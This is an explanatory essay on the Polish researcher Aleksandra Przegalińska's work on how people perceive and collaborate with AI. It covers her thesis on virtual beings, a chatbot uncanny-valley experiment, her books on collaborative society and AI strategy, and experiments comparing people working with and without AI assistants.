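# Aleksandra Przegalińska on human–AI collaboration and AI's role in society

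## Who is Aleksandra Przegalińska, and how did the research on people and machines begin?

Aleksandra Przegalińska (born 1982) is a Polish philosopher and AI researcher who studies how people respond to and work with artificial systems. She is a professor at Kozminski University, a business university in Warsaw, and its vice-rector for innovation and AI. She also holds a fellowship at Harvard's Center for Labor and a Just Economy, and since February 2026 she has sat on the Council for the Future, which advises the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk. Polish audiences know her from radio, television and the press. In her recent work, she argues that people should work with AI rather than be replaced by it.

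Suppose an analyst has to draft a report on last year's sales. Generative AI, such as the model behind a chatbot, produces text, images or other content on request, and it can write some version of this report in a minute. If the company gives such a system its figures and sends out whatever comes back, that is automation, in which a machine does the task in place of a person. If the analyst asks the chatbot for an outline, throws half of it away, writes the part about why sales collapsed in one region and then has the chatbot tighten the prose, that is human–AI collaboration, in which a person and an AI system work on the same task and each contributes to the result. Augmentation means that the analyst does better with AI than alone. Collaboration doesn't guarantee this, since the analyst might spend the afternoon hunting down invented figures and end up with a worse report.

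None of this vocabulary was part of the discussion when Przegalińska began her research. She first asked what sort of thing a chatbot is to the person talking to it.

### Virtual beings

Przegalińska came to AI through the humanities. She studied philosophy, and journalism and communication, at the University of Wrocław, according to the Center for Research on Organizations and Workplaces' *Aleksandra Przegalińska*, a short profile from around the time of her doctorate. According to the Aspen Institute's *Aleksandra Przegalińska*, she chaired a working party on media regulation at the Council of the European Union in Brussels in 2011, and by 2012 she was at The New School for Social Research in New York on a Fulbright scholarship. There she majored in sociology and joined research on identity in Second Life, an online world where users meet through on-screen figures called avatars.

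Przegalińska could apparently have stayed in diplomacy, but she told Lauterbach (2024), in an interview in *Leading Through Disruption*, that a diplomat represents a large structure and she wanted to develop her own voice. She was already interested in the limits of the Turing test, a test of whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation, and in improving chatbots, "which were miserable back then".

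The University of Warsaw awarded Przegalińska a doctorate in philosophy in 2014 for a thesis on the phenomenology of virtual beings, by which she means bots and avatars. Phenomenology is the branch of philosophy that describes how things appear to the person experiencing them, leaving aside what they are made of. The thesis is therefore about what it is like to meet a chatbot, or to act through a body that exists only on a screen.

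Most of the thesis went into a book, *Istoty wirtualne* ("Virtual Beings"; Przegalińska, 2016), which sets out two ways for phenomenologists to deal with technology. They can criticise it from outside, as much of the twentieth-century tradition did, or they can work with cognitive scientists and help build it. Przegalińska chose to help build it. Much of the book follows a dispute about the mind that matters to this choice. On the computational view, thinking means processing symbols and doesn't require a body. The embodied view, which draws on the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, is that thinking depends on having a body that moves about in a world. People talk to chatbots as if someone were there, even though chatbots have no such body.

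To explain why they do so, she looked at ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, and at a later chatbot, A.L.I.C.E. Psica (2017) reports in *Świat pod lupą fenomenologa*, a review of the book, that Przegalińska rejected the easy explanation that users project human traits onto an object, as a child does with a doll. Drawing on the philosopher Edith Stein's work on empathy, she argued that users direct their attention at the personality of another, which makes the encounter a form of empathy. People who program bots should therefore consider how that empathy affects the user. Her claim is about what the user is doing, so it can hold even if ELIZA had no personality, just as a reader can feel for a character in a novel.

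She was more cautious about avatars. She used findings from neuroscience to argue that the physical body is linked to how people represent a body when they use an avatar, but she left open whether it makes sense to speak of an extended, virtual self.

Psica admired the chapters on embodiment but was hard on the rest, including an introduction that runs to almost forty pages and covers too much at once. According to the subtitle, the book explains how phenomenology changed artificial intelligence, but Psica thought it never does and contains rather little about AI. Psica suggested that a fairer subtitle would have referred to how phenomenology changed the way people perceive AI. That seems right, and it also describes what Przegalińska went on to study. Even in the book, she was less interested in how technology can serve society than in how people experience it.

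In the book, "experiment" means Przegalińska's own first-person experience of entering a virtual world, alongside results from other people's laboratories. By observing carefully, she could describe what meeting a bot was like for her, but to learn whether thirty strangers would feel the same, she needed to study them.

### A chatbot with a face

The study that followed was *In the shades of the uncanny valley* (Ciechanowski, Przegalinska and colleagues, 2019). It predates large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, and is best read as history.

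The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed the uncanny valley in 1970. He suggested that people warm to a robot as it becomes more humanlike, but feel uneasy when the likeness is close and still not quite right. The warmth returns only once the likeness is complete. The valley is the dip this unease makes on a graph of liking against human likeness. Mori was thinking of physical robots, and the new question was whether software could produce the same reaction.

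The researchers compared a plain text chatbot, which had no picture, with one whose avatar looked very much like a human. The thirty-one participants filled in detailed questionnaires, which included questions about their willingness to collaborate with a bot, and wore sensors. The team mainly used electromyography, which records the electrical activity of muscles through electrodes on the skin, and combined it with other bodily measurements. Such methods are attractive because they do not depend on what people say. Electrodes on the face can detect the beginnings of a frown that the person would not report or did not notice.

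The avatar with a human face produced an uncanny effect, while the text-only chatbot did not. People perceived the avatar as weirder, more inhuman and less competent than the text-only chatbot, according to *The human side of human-chatbot interaction* (Rapp, Curti and Boldi, 2021), a review of 83 papers on text chatbots.

The sample of 31 people was small, good for detecting large differences but little else. The study also compared only two chatbots, which gives two points on what Mori described as a curve that rises, dips and rises again. Without something in between, such as a cartoonish avatar, it is hard to tell whether people disliked a face that was *almost* human or would have disliked any face on a chatbot. I think the result is suggestive evidence for the uncanny valley, and rather better evidence for the narrower claim that a realistic face did not help in the late 2010s.

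One possible reason is disappointment. Rapp and colleagues describe an experiment by Go and Sundar, with 141 participants, in which a human identity led people to expect more of the conversation. A humanlike face may have similarly raised expectations that the software of the time could not meet. If so, the effect should shrink as the software gets better at conversation, but it would remain if the face itself were the problem.

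Researchers still dispute the causes and even the shape of the uncanny valley, as Ratajczyk's recent doctoral thesis, *Perceiving Artificial Agents*, makes clear. According to the review *From robots to chatbots*, research since the arrival of large language models suggests that text chatbots can also unsettle people when they impersonate a real person, even a kind and sociable one, and that the eeriness disappears when the chatbots disclose what they are. So the eeriness may come partly from the pretence, and not only from a humanlike face.

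Bodily measurements are also hard to interpret. *Human-like, Animal-like, or Object-like*, an experiment with virtual doctors that run on a language model, found no significant differences in the emotions people reported towards different avatars, but the beat-to-beat variation in their heart rhythms was higher with an animal-like avatar and lower with an object-like one. Breathing, posture, mental effort and talking also affect heart rhythm, so this variation is not a direct measure of fear or comfort. The same caution applies to the electrode measurements in the 2019 chatbot research.

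### Why humanlike robots frighten people

Przegalińska gave her own explanation of the unease in *Zrozumieć człowieka* ("To Understand the Human"), a 2019 interview in Academia, the magazine of the Polish Academy of Sciences. She said that people fear systems that resemble them, and that a machine that looks like a robot is much less frightening than one that looks like a person, such as Sophia, a robot with a humanlike face. Such a machine displays human traits, usually imperfectly, and people are confused because they have to deal with it without knowing whether to classify it as alive. She concluded that nobody much wanted such systems at the time.

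The explanation fits the avatar result, though that experiment did not test it. Another experiment bears on it more directly and is harder to reconcile with it. Skjuve and colleagues, whose study Rapp and colleagues also cover, had 28 participants chat with a humanlike text bot, Mitsuku, and looked at whether uncertainty about what it was made people uneasy. Some participants may have found the conversation odd, but they did not find it uncanny. Such uncertainty alone is apparently not enough to frighten people, at least when they cannot see a face. Perhaps the confusion has to be visual. Przegalińska may well have agreed, since her examples in the interview were mostly machines one can see.

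She distinguished this fear of lookalikes from worries she considered better founded. Owners of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, wonder whether it is listening in. Loan applicants may fear that a system will consider only some of the facts, that bank staff will defer to its decision, and that there will be nobody to appeal to. She pointed out that a human clerk might simply believe in an applicant, which a machine will not do. She thought the real dangers came from people misusing AI for market manipulation, hacking, autonomous weapons, and large numbers of bots that spread falsehoods during elections.

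Przegalińska dismissed predictions that machines would replace workers wholesale, and thought the people making them did not know what they were talking about. She had just watched robots play football in Berlin and called it a pathetic spectacle. She expected machines to take over work like sorting fish on a conveyor belt, but argued that most occupations combine many activities and require several kinds of intelligence, including social intelligence. She saw the main trend as finding where AI could support human intelligence.

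The argument about bundles of activities is serious and does not depend on how well robots play football, but her confidence about timing is less convincing. She also said in that interview that humans were far better than machines at logical thinking, which was reasonable in 2019 but would be a very odd claim now. Five years later she told Lauterbach that large language models had "outperformed my wildest expectations". She deserves credit for saying so, but it means that when she made her early forecasts about what machines would leave to people, she, like nearly everyone else, did not foresee how capable these models would become.

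### From philosophy to management

After her doctorate, Przegalińska joined Kozminski University and did postdoctoral research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) Center for Collective Intelligence, which studies how groups of people and computers can act intelligently together. In 2020 she completed her habilitation in a new discipline, management and quality studies. Polish academics need this qualification, which ranks above the doctorate, for a full professorial career.

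I don't think Przegalińska changed subject much when she went from the philosophy of virtual beings to a management department. The profile from the Center for Research on Organizations and Workplaces, written when she had only just submitted her thesis, already gives her main interest as the consequences of bringing artificial beings into people's social *and professional* lives. Her question changed from what the bot is, in the thesis, to how people react to it, in the laboratory. If people are going to share an office with it, the next question is whether they will trust it and get anything done.

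In the business journal article *In bot we trust*, Przegalinska, Ciechanowski and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to measure the performance of companies' customer service chatbots. They combined methods from neuroscience with text mining and machine learning, and argued that successful interaction with a chatbot depends on trust. The sensors come from the uncanny valley work, but the setting is now customer service.

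Two people she met in the United States, both of whom she named to Lauterbach as influences, may have helped. Rosalind Picard founded the Affective Computing group at the MIT Media Lab, which works on machines that recognise and respond to emotion. The economist Richard Freeman had advised Poland's Solidarity movement on forming trade unions, and was thinking about how AI could help people in their jobs. Przegalińska's later research is split roughly between these two subjects, emotion and work.

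Przegalińska's connection to Harvard is through her research on work. Academia announced in 2019 that she would start the following year at Harvard Law School's Labor and Worklife Program. The program has since become the Center for Labor and a Just Economy, so older biographies give a different name. She was a senior research associate at the center from March 2022 and has been a fellow since April 2026, the title now listed on Harvard CLJE's page about her, *Aleksandra Przegalinska*. She also leads EUonAIR, an alliance of European universities that is bringing AI into higher education, and advises CampusAI, a Polish start-up in AI education. CampusAI has an obvious stake in the view that people should learn to work with AI, though Przegalińska held a version of that view long before the company could have influenced her.

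Speaking to Lauterbach, she described AI as a possible "amplifier" and "co-pilot". She is still interested in experience. According to Kozminski University's *Prof. Aleksandra Przegalińska in the Smithsonian global series on women in AI* (2026), she now studies AI above all as a relationship, asking how trust forms between people and intelligent systems, which emotions come with it and what people overlook. The same article says that AI in education should support learning without taking over the student's part as an active thinker.

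## What do the books say about collaboration and about using AI?

Collaboration is the key word in three books Przegalińska co-wrote, but its meaning changes. She wrote about people collaborating with one another over the internet before she wrote much about people collaborating with AI. *Collaborative Society* (2020) is mostly about volunteers, activists and hobbyists. She wrote it with Dariusz Jemielniak, a professor of organisation studies at Kozminski who had already published an ethnography of Wikipedia. The two then wrote a short book for managers about AI. In 2024 she and Tamilla Triantoro of Quinnipiac University published a book about AI as a collaborator.

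### What is a collaborative society?

Jemielniak and Przegalińska start from the observation that people cooperate with non-relatives far more readily than most animals do, a tendency that shows early in childhood. Technology extends this cooperation, because someone who wants help with an encyclopedia or a protest can now find thousands of willing strangers. Németh and Szabó (2022), in a review also titled *Collaborative Society*, quote the book's definition of the result as "an emerging trend that changes the social, cultural, and economic fabric" of human organisation through cooperation that technology fosters.

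The authors also offer other definitions. Németh and Szabó quote one that describes the collaborative society as a series of services and start-ups through which people deal directly with each other. Karoń (2020), reviewing the Polish edition, reports a stricter one, which describes it as the long-term, bottom-up activity of a group whose members have formed particular relationships by collaborating through technology. A trend, a set of start-ups and a lasting group are different things. Someone who books a room on Airbnb for one night, for instance, has used one of the services but has hardly joined a group.

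Przegalińska and Jemielniak titled a chapter "Neither 'Sharing' nor 'Economy'" because they thought both words were wrong in "sharing economy", the usual name for businesses like Uber and Airbnb. Giving a friend a lift is sharing, but Uber sells the lift. And much of what people do together online has little to do with money. In a talk on the book, reported by Northeastern University, Jemielniak said that people apply the term so broadly that it is losing its meaning. He preferred to sort mass collaboration by whether the platform seeks profit and whether its users do.

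| | Users seek profit | Users do not seek profit |
|---|---|---|
| **Platform seeks profit** | Uber, TaskRabbit | Yelp, TripAdvisor |
| **Platform does not seek profit** | Time banks, peer-to-peer lending | Wikipedia, activist networks |

People who review restaurants on Yelp and people who edit Wikipedia both write without pay, but only Yelp's owner uses that writing to run a business.

### How strangers write an encyclopedia

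Wikipedia is the authors' main example of peer production, in which a self-organising community makes something without a firm directing the work. Suppose a volunteer decides to add a death toll to the article on a battle. A second volunteer thinks the number is too high and removes it. The two take the dispute to the article's talk page, a public page for discussing changes, where each has to find published sources. Other editors join in, and they may agree to give a range and name the historians behind each figure. If similar disputes keep arising, editors write a rule about them.

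Editors therefore coordinate much of their work through argument and written rules, where a company would use a manager. At the time of Jemielniak's talk, the English Wikipedia had about six million articles and 29 million discussion and talk pages. Jemielniak and Przegalińska conclude that peer production moves trust from individuals to procedures. A reader does not need to know who entered the death toll if editors enforced the rules on sources. Even Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, has faced opposition from the community.

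Jemielniak went further in the talk and said that conflict makes the collaboration productive. He said the most disputed pages are the best, and the worst are the uncontroversial ones that nobody bothers to research. This is plausible, but disputed subjects also attract more editors and already have more written about them, so their pages may be better because of that attention rather than the conflict.

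Readers are the most obvious beneficiaries, especially those with a phone but no library nearby. Contributors seldom earn money, but Karoń notes that people use peer production to build a portfolio or a professional reputation. Companies benefit too. Google displays Wikipedia's material in its search results, and IBM bought Red Hat, a company built on the volunteer-made Linux operating system. Jemielniak and Przegalińska say that businesses mostly took advantage of open collaboration "rather than giving much back".

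### The harms and the objections

In the book's other cases, people also take over something that institutions used to do, and the authors usually acknowledge a drawback. People who make and remix memes can reach as many people as journalists do, but without comparable ethical standards. Amateur scientists set up their own laboratories, but opponents of vaccination use the same tools to organise. Members of the Quantified Self movement record their own bodily data and share what they learn, but the device makers may be able to sell the data. Przegalińska was the lead author of the chapter on activism and hacktivism, the underground use of technology for political causes. In that chapter, the authors discuss the criticism that online campaigns weaken offline involvement.

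Some of the harm falls on people who never chose to take part. Manufacturing the devices pollutes poorer countries, while richer consumers see only the finished product. Not everyone who would like to collaborate gets to. Jemielniak acknowledged that conflict on Wikipedia drives people away, and that women are only a small fraction of active editors. On Facebook, the authors write, users have "no power, responsibilities, reciprocal rights or influence over their governance".

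Reviewers liked the range of cases but doubted the claim that ties them together. Jemielniak and Przegalińska call online collaboration "the primal force behind many of the changes in modern society". Zygmuntowski, in *When Collaboration Becomes Ubiquitously Digital*, doubts this. If society as a whole were becoming more collaborative, he argues, we would expect less egoism, more trust and more collective action. Perhaps only the part of the population that collaborates online is growing. He adds that sociologists and business scholars had explored the idea before, and that Jemielniak and Przegalińska don't make clear how Wikipedia's bureaucracy differs from a corporation's. Zygmuntowski works at their university, so he deserves more credit for being blunt.

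Karoń thinks the term "collaborative society" describes more than it explains, and that the book's own material is evidence against the hope that such collaboration will bring significant collective change for the better. She would look to established institutions for that change. Both objections seem right. The term covers an encyclopedia and an anti-vaccination network equally well, so it cannot explain why one turned out so much better. The account of Wikipedia's rules explains more of the difference, and it doesn't depend on the larger claim.

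### Advice to managers

In *Strategizing AI in Business and Education*, Przegalinska and Jemielniak (2023) set out to avoid both "rose-colored utopia" and "hyper-apocalyptic gloom". They outline the book's nine chapters in the introduction to the Polish edition, *AI w strategii* ("AI in Strategy").

A chain of furniture shops that is thinking of buying an AI system, for example, should first find out whether the product is AI at all. Przegalińska and Jemielniak cite an estimate that nearly half of the companies calling themselves AI firms have little to do with AI. The chain then has to decide where AI would improve the business. The authors suggest building on the data analysis a firm already does, so if the chain forecasts demand for sofas, it could begin there. It also needs suitable data. Some firms have so much data that they learn nothing from it, while many small and medium-sized ones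 cannot get data of good quality. The authors also discuss the option of deliberately working with less data.

The chain must also decide how to compete. The management scholar Michael Porter distinguished between competing on cost, being distinctive, and focusing on a clearly defined group of customers. Przegalińska and Jemielniak expect AI to favour focus. They add that cooperating with direct competitors is often the fastest way to gain an advantage, and that freely available open-source models give small firms a chance they did not have before.

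The authors see risks in adopting AI both early and late. Pioneers spend heavily for uncertain returns, firms that wait may be too late, and those that stop after one or two unfinished pilot projects will not benefit. The authors also expect AI to become like the internet, which everyone uses and which gives nobody an edge. If so, the furniture chain should think of AI more as a cost of staying in business than as a way to beat its rivals.

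The chapter on collaborative AI matters most for Przegalińska's later work. In it, the authors look at synergy between employees and AI, where the two together do better than either would alone. They say they are assuming that the future belongs to such joint work rather than to automation. That is a reasonable way to begin a management book, but readers who want evidence for the assumption have to look elsewhere.

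Despite its title, the book has no chapter on schools or universities. The introduction mentions education only in a list of sectors that already use AI, along with farming, law and others. A university could ask itself the same questions about vendors and data, but it would find nothing in the book about what students should still learn to do unaided.

On ethics, the authors worry about deepfakes and about a handful of large companies that encourage the use of "black box" models, whose workings outsiders cannot inspect. They favour openness and wider access. Their bibliography includes work on bias in hiring software, mortgage approvals and face recognition. They also tried to set an example by printing the passages written by GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, in a different typeface, and by checking, editing and taking responsibility for them.

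The review missed at least one error, whether a person or GPT-3 drafted it. The opening chapter states that the program AlphaGo Zero beat the Go champion Ke Jie in a 2018 match. No such match took place, but an earlier version of AlphaGo beat him in 2017.

Much of the technical material is now out of date. The authors presented GPT-3 and other text generators as the latest advances, but later systems have overtaken them. They also wrote that people still did better than computers at creative tasks, but only a year later Przegalińska and Triantoro wrote that AI's output rivals human work and sometimes surpasses it. The assumption about joint work also depends on the technology, because a firm has less reason to pair an employee with a system that can finish the task alone. However good the model is, though, a vendor can still exaggerate, bad sales figures still produce bad forecasts, and someone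 still has to take responsibility for the result.

### AI as a partner

Przegalińska and Triantoro devote all of *Converging Minds* (2024) to collaboration with AI, which had previously been one chapter. They define "collaborative AI" as AI that works as an interactive partner and adds to what people can do instead of replacing them. Jaskowska (2024), in *Jak zostać ludzkim jednorożcem w erze algorytmów?* ("How to Become a Human Unicorn in the Age of Algorithms"), lists the forms this can take. A person and an AI may work separately towards a common goal, the AI may extend what the person does, or it may join a group as an equal member. A fourth form mixes these, and in a fifth, which Przegalińska and Triantoro call synergistic, the person and the AI continually respond to each other. (Constant exchange does not guarantee synergy in the sense of a better result.) The AI can act as critic,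 style editor, source of ideas or subject expert. The "human unicorn" is the worker who manages all this well. Przegalińska and Triantoro reject the pursuit of artificial general intelligence, AI with the full breadth of human ability, and think that AI which complements people is more useful and less risky.

In the open-access chapter *AI in Research, Innovation and Education* (2024), they also take up the question about students that the management book passed over. They recall that teachers once feared calculators and later accepted them, but find the comparison only partly comforting. People can hand over arithmetic without losing much, whereas writing is also how they organise their thoughts and build arguments. They call it "cognitive outsourcing" when a student cannot say anything without first consulting a chatbot. They want people to check AI's output and decide how far to trust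 it based on the task and the stakes. This is sensible, but teachers still have to work out which essays students should write alone.

Jaskowska found the book accessible and important, but in places too repetitive and general, with phrasing typical of ChatGPT. The authors did use ChatGPT and other chatbots to write it, and said they had tried to keep the text from sounding generated. Jaskowska also objected that they often discuss how AI could help with climate change but never mention the energy and water it consumes. This omission is odd because Przegalińska and Jemielniak had written four years earlier about how digital devices harm the environment. CampusAI, the start-up Przegalińska advises, published the Polish edition, and the book includes a case study of building the company's platform.

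### Does cooperation with AI follow from cooperation between people?

Przegalińska and Jemielniak present collaboration and the use of AI as connected. In *AI w strategii* they say that they look at AI through collaboration, openness and wider access, and that they took a similar path in *Collaborative Society*. The connection is straightforward in much of the book, where people work with other people, as when programmers share an open-source model or rival firms cooperate. It is less clear when an employee drafts a report with a chatbot, because the employee is not working with another person.

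The authors define open collaboration as work by people who "share a common goal but are loosely coordinated". Wikipedia's editors want a good encyclopedia, or at least a good article on the subject they care about. They can refuse a task, argue for a different rule, or leave, and because they can leave, the others have some reason to listen. A chatbot can produce objections when asked, and it may decline a request, but it did not choose the project and cannot withdraw its labour to get better terms.

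In the last chapter of *Collaborative Society* (2020), on which Przegalińska took the lead, she and Jemielniak asked "Who counts as part of collaborative society?" and discussed the good and the harm that bots might do. *Converging Minds* comes closest to an answer. In it, Przegalińska and Triantoro describe a partnership that depends on complementary strengths, with people bringing intuition, emotion and lived experience, and AI bringing computing power and the ability to find patterns. They add that people should always make the final decision, because AI can't understand empathy, social justice and moral responsibility, at least for now.

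That is a coherent case for using AI, but it hardly describes the kind of cooperation found on Wikipedia. Two things can have complementary strengths without a common purpose, as a surgeon and a scanner do. It is also hard to see how an AI can be an equal member of a team, as in one of the forms above, if it may never have the final say. "Partner" seems to be partly a metaphor here, and a reader who takes it literally may expect loyalty or candour that the AI may not provide.

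Some of what Przegalińska and Jemielniak found on Wikipedia also applies to AI. If trust can rest on procedures rather than individuals, people can in principle rely on an AI's work without treating the AI as a colleague, so long as someone checks it in a way that others can inspect. Przegalińska and Triantoro compare Britannica, where experts choose the content, with Wikipedia, where the crowd does, and ChatGPT, where an algorithm generates it. They worry that it is becoming harder to know what to trust. A Wikipedia reader who doubts a death toll can open the talk page and see who objected and why, but a chatbot's answer has no such record.

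The concern about power also applies here. An employee who uses a commercial chatbot has little say in how the provider changes it, and in this respect is much more like the Facebook user described in *Collaborative Society* than the Wikipedia editor. Open models would help somewhat because a firm can keep running a version that suits it, but the employee may still have no say in the firm's choice.

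Other scholars argue in *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024) that mixed communities of people and machines need their own theory. They draw on examples including financial trading and an open-collaboration community, and urge engineers to design AI to deal with other machines as well as with people. Przegalińska focuses more on individual workers, and experiments can test whether they do better with a machine partner.

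## What happened when people worked with AI in the experiments?

From February 2022 to January 2026, Przegalińska led a research project on whether virtual assistants help people with knowledge work, meaning work that mainly produces information, judgement or ideas. Poland's National Science Centre, a public research funder, gave it 709,080 złoty, according to Kozminski University's *Virtual assistants as support in knowledge work*. In an abstract for the Centre, she planned to build an assistant on GPT-3, interview people about working with AI, run an experiment on marketing tasks, and repeat it in a laboratory with sensors that pick up emotion, as in the uncanny valley experiment.

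The abstract's premise is that AI should support human work, not replace it, and its question is what features an AI would need to create synergy with employees. Synergy is harder to show than augmentation, because an experiment also has to measure how well the AI does alone.

Przegalińska had already argued for close collaboration in *Cobots in knowledge work* (Sowa, Przegalinska and Ciechanowski, 2021). She and her co-authors borrowed the word "cobot" from factories, where it means a robot that works beside people, and applied it to AI in managerial jobs. They distinguished several levels of proximity between a person and an AI, surveyed 366 people about their preferences, and took six participants through scenarios and interviews about virtual assistants. They concluded that closer collaboration raises productivity and that people and AI should work closely together. Stated preferences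 and six interviews are weak evidence for this, because they can show what people want from an assistant but hardly whether people get more done with one.

### Selling chewing gum with a chatbot

*Collaborative AI in the workplace*, published in the *International Journal of Information Management* in 2025, reports the marketing experiment. An October 2023 draft, *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration*, appears to describe the same study. The 94 participants were mostly graduate and executive students at a Polish business school, many of them managers. Each played a marketer whose client wanted a campaign for a "neuroactive" chewing gum.

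The researchers randomly assigned 43 people to work with an assistant built on GPT-3.5 and 51 to work alone. They had designed the assistant to ask questions and give shorter answers than ChatGPT, so that people would have to keep contributing. Three marketing experts then scored the work from 1 to 5.

| Task | Type of task | Average score with AI | Average score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe a typical customer | Routine, simple | 3.10 | 2.09 |
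| Analyse the competitors | Routine, complex | 3.33 | 2.06 |
| Write an advertisement | Creative, simple | 3.17 | 2.05 |
| Name the product | Creative, complex | 3.51 | 2.80 |

Across all four tasks, people with the assistant averaged 3.27 and people without it averaged 2.25. The judges agreed only moderately, but random disagreement would be more likely to obscure a difference this large than to create it. This is good evidence of augmentation, at least for short marketing tasks.

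The researchers chose the tasks using a theory called task-technology fit, which holds that a tool helps only as far as it suits the task. A spreadsheet, for example, suits a budget better than a letter. In this experiment the AI helped with every task, but least with the naming task.

Their other theory, the resource-based view, holds that a firm gains a lasting advantage over its rivals from resources it controls that are valuable, rare, and hard to copy or replace. The researchers argue in the draft that AI fits this description, but they compared individuals, not firms, and any rival can rent the same model. Przegalińska and Jemielniak's comparison of AI with the internet is more convincing.

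In the draft's abstract, the researchers also claim that humans outperformed AI in creative tasks. The experiment can't show this, because nobody measured the AI working alone. The researchers relied on indirect evidence, such as the more varied vocabulary in people's messages to the chatbot. They also found that the 13 people with a lot of experience of generative AI did better than the 12 with none on every task except naming the product, and concluded that firms should train their staff. But experienced users may differ in other ways, and the researchers suggested training novices in a further experiment.

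### An expert that did not exist yet

Older expert systems applied rules that programmers had taken from human specialists. *From Expert Systems to Generative Artificial Experts* (Sowa and Przegalinska, 2025), published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, proposed a "generative artificial expert" that would combine specialist knowledge with generative AI. It would have an invented persona and "bounded autonomy", meaning it could act by itself within set limits. For example, an artificial tax expert might draft a return and ask for missing receipts but leave the filing to a person.

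The full definition has seven traits, and Sowa and Przegalinska wrote that no existing system had all of them, though some were starting to come close. The paper is conceptual, so it offers no evidence that people would work better with such an expert than with a plain chatbot. The persona in particular needs testing, because a human face did not help the chatbot in the uncanny valley experiment.

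### One employee, two versions of the AI

Designers of such a system also have to decide how much initiative it should take. Przegalińska, Jesús Mascareño, Burkhard Wörtler and Leon Ciechanowski tested this in an experiment published in 2026 in *Computers in Human Behavior Reports*. They studied proximal collaboration, or working closely with an AI that starts exchanges, offers ideas unasked and takes an equal part. They describe the experiment in Kozminski University's *When working closely with AI backfires*.

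The researchers recruited 221 knowledge workers in Germany and the Netherlands, from technology, consulting, professional services and other industries. Each had to develop a business idea with an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the researchers randomly assigned each person one of two versions of the agent.

Suppose a consultant named Lena gets the close partner. The agent opens with "Let's put our minds together — what should we do first?" She mentions a service that rents out empty meeting rooms. Before she has thought about who would pay for it, the agent adds two more ideas and asks what she thinks. It builds on her answer, and soon there is a long list.

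If Lena gets the distant version instead, nothing happens until she types something. She describes the meeting rooms, asks who might pay, reads the reply, and asks for other ideas only when she wants them. With either version, she then picks the best idea from the session and writes a plan for carrying it out.

Trained raters with business expertise scored the choices and the plans. For idea selection, people who worked with the close, more active partner scored 2.76 out of 5 on average, while those with the distant partner scored 3.24. The difference nearly disappeared when the ideas in the pool were highly original.

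The quality of the plans depended on how much of the AI's language people carried into the final version, which the researchers call reliance on AI. Among people who used little of it, those with the close partner wrote worse plans. This disadvantage was much smaller among people who used a lot, and they wrote better plans overall, whichever version of the AI they had worked with.

Przegalińska and her co-authors advise firms to keep AI as a consultant when people choose between projects or strategies. This is a real change from the cobots study, where she recommended that people and AI work closely together. She deserves credit for testing that idea and publishing a result against it.

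The authors note that they used a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to recruit, and a controlled setting. Collaboration at work is messier and lasts longer. Lena might learn to ignore an eager partner after a week, or might come to depend on it. The authors want the experiment repeated in other industries and cultures, and over longer periods.

### Was Lena distracted?

The researchers explain the result with the theory of distributed cognition, the idea that people and their tools can share thinking. Sharing helps with routine work, but they argue that choosing well takes a sustained train of thought, which Lena loses if she has to read suggestions, reply to them and judge ideas all at once. By their explanation, original ideas help because they are interesting enough to regain her attention, and the AI's text helps with the plan because it gives her a ready-made structure.

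This interpretation is plausible, but Kozminski University reports no direct measure of attention, such as eye movements or performance on a second task. Lena also chooses *after* the ideas have come in, so the distraction would need to have a lasting effect, perhaps because she never took the ideas in properly. A simple test would give half the participants a quiet break before they choose, which should help if distraction is the problem.

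Another possible explanation is that Lena feels less responsible for a choice when the AI has acted as her equal, or that she favours an idea because they worked on it together. The role of originality also has a simpler explanation, since even a careless choice will score well if almost every idea in the pool is good. Originality and quality are different, but the more original ideas may well also be the better ones here.

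The finding about reliance is even harder to interpret because the researchers randomly assigned people to a version of the agent, but people chose how much of its text to use. Some may have used more because they received better suggestions. GPT-4o also writes tidy plans, so someone who pasted in its text without reading it might have scored well too. The researchers recommend using AI's suggestions selectively, but measuring shared language doesn't show whether someone edited the text carefully or copied everything.

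It is also unclear whether closeness itself caused the damage. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, Hosanagar and Ahn (2024) had 285 students write one story without AI and another with ChatGPT 3.5, and assigned them to three ways of working. In the first, the AI did everything and the student could only approve or reject its work. In the second, the student came up with the idea and the outline, and the AI drafted and edited. In the third, called Copilot, the student and the AI worked together throughout.

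The clearest losses came when the AI led. Stories scored 0.43 points lower in overall quality than with Copilot on a seven-point scale, and the students who had written best on their own did less well than under the other two arrangements. The students also felt they had less flexibility. Copilot was no worse than letting students do the early creative work alone, although it involved the most continuous exchange and the distraction account might therefore lead us to expect poor stories.

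Writing a story is different from choosing a business idea, so the two experiments don't contradict each other. But Przegalińska's close partner differed from the distant one in several ways at once: it talked more, contributed more ideas, and left the person less clearly in charge. Hosanagar and Ahn give some reason to suspect the loss of control. If they are right, Lena could talk to the AI all day without harm as long as she led the work.

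### Better than a person, worse than the best

Neither of Przegalińska's experiments measured the AI alone, so neither can show synergy. Two meta-analyses by other researchers combine results from many experiments that can. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) used 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI.

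These studies measure different things, such as accuracy in one and a judge's score in another. To compare them, the researchers use Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two groups in terms of how much individual scores usually vary:

*g* = *J* × (average of the first group − average of the second group) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average, and *J* is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples. In the chewing gum experiment, the averages differed by 1.02 points and the standard deviation within the groups was about 0.67, so *g* was about 1.5.

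| | 2024, mostly older AI | 2026, generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Person with AI, compared with person alone** | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| **Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone** | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.53 means the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people working alone. This solidly supports augmentation. The effect in the chewing gum experiment is nearly three times as large, but smaller experiments in the 2026 analysis tended to have larger effects, so a bigger repeat of that experiment would probably show a smaller one.

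Only 171 of the results in the 2026 analysis included a score for the AI alone. In those, the human and AI together did significantly worse than whichever of them did better alone. This comparison is slightly harsh, because researchers know afterwards which one did better, while a manager has to guess beforehand. Also, when the two are about equal, whichever happened to score higher sets the standard. Even so, it is hard to find general synergy in these figures.

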